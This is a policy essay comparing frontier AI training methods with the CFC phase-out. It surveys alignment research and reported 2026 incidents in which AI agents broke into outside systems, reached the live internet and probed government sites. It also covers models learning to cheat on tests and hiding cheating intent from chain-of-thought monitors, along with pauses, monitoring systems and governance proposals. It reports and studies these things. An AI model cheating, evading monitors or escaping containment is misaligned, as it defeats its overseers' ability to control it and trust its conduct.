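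Character training before reinforcement learning does not seem to be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes 20-billion-parameter models that went through three stages of character training and still learned to cheat when reinforcement learning rewarded it.

Two other candidates are at an early stage. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from suspicious examples to one part of the network, which developers can then remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes tests in six toy settings on a model with 135 million parameters. In these tests, penalizing the cheating that a monitor could detect did not stop the cheating it missed. Gradient routing also had trouble in an addition task, where the model cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped which cheats the monitor could detect. *Evaluation-Conditioned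 Training* (2026) proposes labelling training examples by how strictly someone checked them, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that goes with strict checking. Its two experiments were deliberately small.

### Going back to the previous version

OpenAI had a much easier choice in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

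Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version was a drop-in substitute because it had been running in the same product days earlier. OpenAI lost only the update's improvements, such as fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It did not give up reinforcement learning or decide that user ratings were too dangerous to use. Reverting the update was more like recalling a bad batch than phasing out a chemical, and it would not have fixed a fault that earlier versions shared.

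### A predictor instead of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more fundamental change. They argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited means of acting. It would estimate how likely claims are to be true and explain its reasoning.

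In the long-term plan, developers would train this system from scratch, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). It would consider many theories of how the world works and weight each by how well it fits the evidence:

P(harm | evidence) = sum over theories of P(harm | theory) × P(theory | evidence)

Suppose another AI proposes installing a software patch. The Scientist AI gives 70% probability to a theory in which the patch has a 1% chance of causing harm, and 30% to a theory in which the chance is 50%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. If the operator's limit were 5%, the patch would be blocked, even though the risk is only 1% under the more likely theory.

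*AI Safety* (2026) describes two ways to keep such a predictor honest. Training would not reward it for how its answers affect the world, so it would have no incentive to steer events. The training data would also separate claims from facts. For instance, the data would record that a company said its product was safe, and the system would still have to judge whether that was true.

The design is known, but its main development in 2026 is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that such a system would be accurate and safe, and sets out requirements for a concrete design. Nobody appears to have trained one large enough to measure its penalty. That penalty could be high, because many customers now pay for agents that carry out tasks, and a system that only predicts would not do that work. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agent-like behaviour could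 still arise in unexpected ways.

A Scientist AI could be useful sooner as a guardrail that checks the actions of ordinary agents. Developers could add one without rebuilding those agents, but they would still be training the agents by the old method, so the guardrail would be more like a way to catch CFC leaks than a substitute for CFCs.

### Changing what models read

Developers could also remove stories of dangerous AI from the pretraining text, or add better ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

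The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%, with the filter flagging about 9% of the pretraining documents. Adding invented documents about AIs that behave well, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The benefit extended to questions on topics the documents had not covered, and much of it remained after post-training.

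The performance penalty was small. Across seven benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49%, the filtered model 48%, and the models with added documents 45% to 47%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because training each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and repeating the runs was too expensive. The added documents also worked when the team used them only in the last 1% of pretraining, which would make the method easy to adopt.

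But the added documents did much less in a larger test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports training a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on about 230,000 of the same documents. They helped a little on the multiple-choice questions, but on realistic conversations and tasks the model did no better overall than one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The documents caused no significant loss of ability. OpenAI did not test filtering, and it left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the result does not rule out every version of the idea.

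Tice and colleagues also found that their documents did not prevent the wider misalignment caused by training on a narrow bad behaviour, so the documents could not replace inoculation prompting.

Other 2026 results are more encouraging. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents by training models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, before the usual alignment training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Both methods add to the existing process without replacing it. Pachocki warns that models that start with good habits can lose them under further training on very hard goals, because they learn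 to bend their reasoning to reach the goal.

### One system for one job

Some jobs may not need a general model. Many biologists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which cannot send an email or break into a computer. A narrow system is already commercial for that job, but a customer who wants one assistant to write code, search the web and book flights could hardly use it as a substitute.

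The penalty therefore has to be judged separately for each use, as it was for CFCs. A specialized system may match or beat a general one at its task, but developers would have to build many such systems and would lose the ability to combine their skills. Nobody seems to have measured how much of general models' current work specialized ones could do.

Narrow systems can also score well without doing the intended task. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The fault was harmless because the agent could do nothing outside the game. Narrowness would be much less reassuring in a system built to find security flaws.

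### Problems with no substitute

The options look different when they are sorted by the fault they are meant to fix.

| Fault | Best candidate | Readiness | Measured penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery introduced by one update | The previous version | Drop-in | Loss of the update's improvements |
| Cheating that leads to wider misalignment | Inoculation prompting | Nearly drop-in, already in use | Little loss of skills in four early settings |
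| Imitation of bad AIs in the training text | Filtering | Known | About 1 point on benchmarks |
| Imitation of bad AIs in the training text | Added documents | Known, with poor results in a larger test | 2 to 4 points in small models, none found in the larger one |
| Cheating on automatic tests | Closing loopholes, gradient routing | Closing loopholes is in use but incomplete; gradient routing is known | Not established |
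| Dangerous goals in capable agents | Scientist AI | Known | Not measured |
| Bad behaviour in situations unlike training | None | | |

The last fault is the most serious. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models carry their training over to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

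Sometimes developers cannot identify the method they would need to replace. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic looked for the cause of one fault, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the exercise was real. It searched training data going back to the Claude 4 models and found no single cause. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the fault, but the company calls the field "unsettled science".

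It is also hard to show that a safer method works. AI researchers have no equivalent of the standard toxicity tests that chemical companies ran on HFC-134a. Qi and colleagues' model attacked other companies' systems in simulations, yet they found its misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests. Golechha and colleagues saw hints of another difficulty. A misaligned model behaved better when they told it that it was being tested than when they told it to act well, though they tried this on only two models and the differences were small.

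## Have AI developers held back without an alternative?

AI developers have held back, but only briefly. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training after its agents reached computer systems that should have been closed to them. The first pause lasted two weeks and the second at most eleven days. Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet. Neither company had another way to train its models. OpenAI went back to reinforcement learning each time, mainly because it had built stronger barriers around the models and was watching them more closely. Executives also called for industry-wide limits, but by early December the companies had not agreed on any.

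### The pauses of July and August

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped limited internal use of a model it had trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests and to work on the model's alignment over long tasks.

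The company went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first shut down any research job in which a frontier model (one of its most capable) could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

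OpenAI paused because of both the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this internal policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. By pausing in August, OpenAI was therefore partly keeping an earlier promise, as DuPont had with its phase-out. Each company decided for itself whether the evidence met its condition.

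Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. But the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The permanent cost may be larger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs extra computing equal to about 20% of that used by the monitored work. If the company had a fixed amount of computing for both, it would have to cut the monitored work by about 17% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), though it could avoid the cut by buying more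 computers.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test that involved tools.

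OpenAI also changed its training by applying its main alignment techniques at more stages, improving the reward signals that discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about their actions. These changes adjust reinforcement learning without replacing it. Pachocki writes that rewarding good conduct during such training can work very well in the average case but can also be "brittle", because it depends on which situations the training covers.

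Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI launched Astra only days before Pachocki published his warning of 6 September. The pause may have delayed Astra, but OpenAI released it within three weeks of announcing that the model's capabilities had helped cause the pause.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this training, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports the company's admission that its argument relied on the model having no way to reach the live internet, and on monitoring to catch any attempt that succeeded. According to the same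 article, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again.

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The full halt was probably shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company decided to pause on or just after Friday 25 September, a few hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. If so, everything covered by the pause was stopped for about six days.

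The timing also leaves some doubt about why OpenAI paused. OpenAI attributed the pause to the network failure, which it had known about for days. It widened the halt just as it faced bad publicity over other incidents, when legislators and AI experts were already pressing companies to slow down. The network failure was reason enough to stop the affected run, but OpenAI may have stopped the rest partly out of embarrassment.

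OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days into the full halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company called complete safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet holding itself to that standard.

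OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended. It would no longer give frontier models live internet access during training, Campbell reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). By November, its strongest models were continually testing the barriers, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

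Under this restriction, OpenAI still had a substitute for live web access, which was a stored copy of the web. The agent that escaped in September was already supposed to be working from one, so OpenAI knew how to train models to search without a live connection. A stored copy goes out of date and cannot respond as a real website does, but the company could keep training with it.

### Anthropic's tests

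Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension.

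The suspension applied to tests, so it did not require Anthropic to stop any training. It may even make some dangers harder to find, because a model may behave differently on an imitation website if it can tell the site is fake. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up more when it paused some high-risk training environments for several weeks to build better monitoring.

### Why the work resumed

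Better containment and monitoring explain most of the decisions to resume. In September the immediate problem was a hole in a network restriction, which engineers could find and close within days. The agent's willingness to use the hole was a separate problem, and nobody knew how to train a model that could be trusted not to use it. OpenAI could resume once the hole was closed because it did not require a solution to the second problem first.

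The August pause is a less clear case, since OpenAI changed its alignment training as well as its security. It reported specific new security barriers and alert times, but mostly described its alignment work as still in progress. It kept the largest run on hold partly to gather "more evidence of alignment". No other episode here came as close to making progress on the training itself a condition for continuing.

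With halons, better containment had allowed governments to end production. OpenAI improved its containment so that it could carry on training.

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company therefore relies on monitoring to catch what those environments fail to contain, and one of its main monitoring methods is becoming less reliable.

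### Leaving the written reasoning alone

That method is to read what a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem. If a model plans to cheat, it often writes the plan down. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalizing a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model hid the intention and kept cheating. They advised developers to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning directly, even when doing so would make a model look better behaved.

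In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave similar advice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that written reasoning was a useful but fragile source of evidence and asked developers to consider how training decisions might damage it. The paper was advice from individual researchers and did not bind their employers.

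OpenAI had been following such a rule for some time. Pachocki writes that when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's reasoning from users so that nobody would later feel pressure to train the reasoning to look more presentable. A secondary aim was to stop competitors from copying the model's abilities by training on its reasoning, so the rule also had a commercial benefit.

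Pachocki says OpenAI has "strived to maintain" the rule, which is weaker than saying it has always kept it. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is no longer clear where the protected reasoning ends. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's tests show that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable.

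The last two causes would remain even if every developer followed the rule perfectly. Forlini adds that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that written reasoning does not always reveal a model's real aims. OpenAI has responded by adding the detectors that monitor internal activity, and Pachocki hopes to combine the two methods. The rule against training the reasoning has preserved some useful evidence, but monitoring has still become worse than it was.

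### What the leaders promised

In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later, but the statement did not commit any company to doing so.

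In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), he pointed to the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in its own development. He proposed action within companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026).

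The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to "new commitments" from the companies' leaders, but an executive's essay and other executives' support for it cannot be enforced. OpenAI also promised that month to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules, support four California bills and develop voluntary standards with its competitors. Supporting legislation did not oblige it to limit its own training in the meantime.

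The companies did sign one document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary. Altman says the signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors might find a reason to stop a training run, but these deadlines do not require any company to slow down.

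The American government was not about to require it either. A few days before the signing, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Britain's AI Security Institute is working with companies on best practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not trying to impose requirements.

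Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, objects that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". Wagman similarly argues that neither the United States nor China will slow down without some confidence that the other has done so. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for a week or two without waiting for its competitors. They are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year, which would give a competitor time to overtake it.

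### Pachocki's ceiling

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a more specific limit in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

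He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. Scores for OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to work less well at that level.

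Comparing companies by this measure is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for each add up to −120. The model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 1.0, and the one that divides it into 150 scores 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic look closer to the ceiling. OpenAI staff replied that the figures were easy to adjust and that nobody had proposed a particular rule yet.

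A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from post-training. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of it, and post-training is also where models learn to cheat on tests. Pachocki says the limits should use other measurements too, but he has not said which.

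Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that researchers would keep finding better training techniques while the ceiling was in place, so models could improve very quickly once someone lifted it. He would rather limit computing power. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a ceiling that depended on such evidence could last a long time, and companies would be tempted to choose an easier milestone.

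The proposal resembles the worldwide limit on CFC emissions that DuPont supported in 1986. Both would hold an industry near its existing level while research continued, and both would apply to competitors. But Pachocki does not specify a first limit or a starting date. The milestone also concerns monitoring, so once developers reached it, they could return to the same training method.

OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores, and Pachocki says this gives competitors a clearer view of its progress. Altman endorsed the proposal immediately. Anthropic has said it prefers to track what models can do, though Don't Worry About the Vase complains that it has not named a specific measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that agreement was already proving difficult in October, when Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. No other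 major developer appears to have accepted a common limit since.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, and others think training should stop. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

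The report describes employees' opinions and does not announce a decision. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's perplexity figures support one part of the report because they include an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, the company's newest public model.

A company that kept a model internal would lose sales, but it could still use the model for research, including research on the next model. Keeping the model internal would also do little about the kind of incident that led to the pauses, because those incidents happened during training, testing and internal use. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

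### Freeze, cut or phase-out

The CFC treaty's terms fit these episodes if a freeze means temporarily holding a model or a line of training where it is, a cut means reducing a practice, and a phase-out means ending it.

| Episode | Grade | Was there another way to do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops staff using a long-running model, July | Freeze | Yes, other models |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced in August | Freeze | No |
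| OpenAI adds monitoring, from August | Cut of up to about 17% in the monitored work, if computing is fixed | Yes, buying more computing |
| Anthropic pauses high-risk training environments for several weeks | Freeze | Partly, other environments |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Freeze | No |
| OpenAI ends live internet access in frontier training | Phase-out of one practice | Yes, a stored copy of the web |
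| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations, October | Phase-out of one practice, possibly temporary | Partly, tests without live websites |
| OpenAI avoids training written reasoning | Phase-out in intention, with growing exceptions | Partly, rewarding only results |
| Pachocki's common limits | Freeze, if companies adopt them | No |

The two freezes with no alternative ended within about two weeks, though OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The lasting restrictions covered narrower practices that the companies could at least partly replace. No developer has phased out reinforcement learning or set a date for doing so.

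## Could misalignment findings lead to a phase-out with no alternative ready?

Findings of misalignment alone probably could not end the use of the main AI training methods. They could justify a freeze, or limits on particular uses, while researchers look for something better. Governments acted on CFCs before replacements were ready, so the CFC record supports pessimists less than they often assume. But in 1987 governments could roughly estimate when replacements would arrive and what they would cost, and nobody can make those estimates for AI.

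### The argument from missing substitutes

A pessimist could put the case like this:

1. Governments and firms phase out a profitable technology only if they have a substitute at a bearable cost.
2. AI developers have no such substitute for the main methods of training general models, which are pretraining on vast amounts of text and large-scale reinforcement learning.
3. Evidence that these methods produce misaligned models does not supply a substitute.
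4. So such evidence alone will not lead to a phase-out of the methods.

The conclusion follows only if "substitute" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, so the pessimist needs a "yes" in both columns of the table below.

| How ready must the substitute be? | Have governments always waited for one? | Do AI developers lack one? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | No. HFC-134a was years from sale when governments agreed to halve CFC use | Yes, for general models |
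| Tested | No. Nobody had finished testing HFC-134a for toxicity | Yes, for general models |
| Known | Perhaps. Most large uses of CFCs had at least a candidate | No. Bengio's Scientist AI exists as a design |

No row has a clear yes in both columns, so the argument fails as it stands. A pessimist can repair it by claiming that governments phase out a valuable technology only when someone credible can tell them when a substitute will be ready and what it will cost. This fits the CFC case. In 1986 DuPont said that volume production of alternatives was about five years away, and in 1987 EPA's experts expected them to cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs. Those figures were rough, but governments could plan around them. Nobody appears to have given either figure for a Scientist AI. Halons are a partial exception to this premise, because governments ended production while some users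 had only recycled stocks to rely on.

### Inventing under pressure

The best reply to premise 1 is that limits can lead companies to develop substitutes. Dugoua found that patents on CFC replacements rose steeply only after governments had signed the treaty. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the Antarctic ozone hole in the 1980s, discussed the parallel with AI in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. She called it an "urban myth" that chemical companies had replacements ready. She also agreed when a host suggested that AI companies would not look for another method until someone put pressure on them.

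The episode's other example is car exhaust. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut smog-forming emissions from new cars by 90% without telling them how. Industry leaders came to Washington to say the cut was impossible. During a break, a General Motors engineer told a committee staff member that if Congress asked for a clean car, the company would build one. Carmakers developed the catalytic converter for mass production and reached the target somewhat late.

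In both cases, however, engineers already had a candidate to develop. Chemists had identified HFC-134a years before the treaty, and inventors had designed catalytic converters for cars in the 1950s. AI researchers have no comparable candidate for fixing the most serious fault, which is bad behaviour in situations unlike training. Pachocki says they lack even a satisfactory theory of it. A deadline can speed up work on a known candidate, but it is much less likely to produce a new idea.

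Electronics firms are a counterexample to this objection, because many found ways to do without CFC-113 soon after 1987, when the known substitutes were poor. But they could quickly test whether a circuit board was clean enough, and AI developers have no comparable test. A developer under a deadline might adopt a training method that only appeared to remove a dangerous tendency, and nobody might notice until the model was in use.

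### Managing without new general models

*How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* points out that the ozone treaty let small amounts of the chemicals continue for essential uses with no alternative, subject to time limits and review by an impartial technical body. Contrary to Premise 2, the treaty did not require a substitute that could do everything the old method did. An AI agreement could similarly leave narrow systems unrestricted and allow a few general models for work that nothing else can do.

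A halt to training would also leave existing models in service. Halon owners relied on the gas already in their cylinders. AI users would be better placed, because running a model does not use it up. They would lose future improvements but keep the assistant they have. This makes a halt much easier to bear than "phase-out" suggests, provided existing models are safe enough to keep using. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The break-ins of 2026 have made this concern more pressing.

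Exemptions for AI would be harder to restrict to their intended uses than exemptions for CFCs were. A CFC inhaler could not be used for refrigeration, but a general model trained for medical research might also be able to write malicious code.

The main objection to managing without new general models is commercial, because customers pay for an assistant that can move from one task to the next. CFCs brought in roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides general models and could lose most of their business. Google is closer to DuPont's position because it has advertising income, though it has also invested heavily in AI.

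In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft agreement, compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with the chipmaker Nvidia's market value at the time, $4 trillion. The first figure is presumably a year's sales, while the second is the value of a company's shares. Still, no reasonable adjustment would make the two industries similar in size.

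Scher also mentioned that AI developers have a reason for restraint that DuPont lacked. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would endanger the company that built it, while the ozone hole was no special threat to DuPont. Suppose a superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to its developer if aligned, and the developer would count its own destruction as a $20 trillion loss. Building it is then a bad bet if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%. Convincing evidence of a higher chance would give the developer a reason to stop even with no substitute.

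That reasoning doesn't hold if the developer expects a rival to build the system anyway, because stopping would then give up the profit without removing the danger. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

### Who would gain from a restriction?

DuPont could profit from a ban on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements. No leading AI developer has a safer training method to sell as a replacement. A company with a working Scientist AI would have DuPont's reason to lobby for restrictions, and so would a company whose narrow systems were losing customers to general models. Nvidia would be more like the methyl bromide producers, who had nothing else to sell to their customers, although Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing models.

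If governments stopped large new training runs but left existing models on the market, the leading developers might gain something, because they would be safe from new competitors. CFC producers similarly profited from limits on supply. But investors in these developers are paying in large part for future products, which a freeze would delay or prevent.

Some executives say they would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such statements commit them to little while the condition remains unmet, but they resemble DuPont's preference for a worldwide limit over an American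 one.

Governments have also shown little interest in limiting AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry because so many of the largest companies are American. They think a lasting system of international rules may emerge only after a crisis. In the ozone case, by contrast, the country with the largest CFC producer led the campaign for cuts.

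### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for stopping without a substitute is a draft published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its limits depend on how many basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses in training, and MIRI's *Summary* gives the thresholds.

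| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the maximum. People could still use existing models that they had no reason to think dangerous, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

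The draft relies on control of AI chips, which could serve some of the purpose that trade measures served for CFCs. Alex Baxter makes this comparison directly in an online essay, with computing power as the quantity to measure, as CFC production was in the 1980s. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips. Under the draft, inspectors would track chips as they left such factories. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

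A country that could not make its own chips would have a strong reason to join. As with CFCs, a country that could make its own would feel less pressure to join, which is one reason to have China as a founding member instead of a target of that pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Chips also differ from CFCs in ways that weaken trade measures. A refrigerator factory needed a steady supply of CFCs, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied by anyone who obtains it. Cutting off chips would also block harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Scher acknowledges that the technology for checking what chips are doing is at an early stage.

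Induced innovation could also work against the agreement. Governments weighted the limit on CFCs by the harm each did to ozone, so the easiest way to sell more was to find a less harmful chemical. A limit on FLOP encourages developers to get the same capability from less computing, which makes a model cheaper to train without making it safer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year:

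computing needed after t years = computing needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years and fall below the limit a few months later. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and on some kinds of hardware. Scher calls this restriction one of the weaker parts of the plan, because research is hard to monitor. The restriction might also cover work on safer methods if those methods also made models more capable.

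The draft would let a halt begin without a substitute, but it effectively requires one before the halt can end. Its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up America's technological lead. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and propose that countries start with smaller steps, such as sharing information and notifying each other of large training runs.

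### What a diagnosis is worth without a cure

Premise 3 is true, but a finding can help people judge possible solutions before they have one. Once scientists knew that chlorine was destroying ozone, they could judge a new chemical before anyone built a factory for it. A compound without chlorine or bromine would pass. A good account of misalignment might give researchers a similar test for new training methods.

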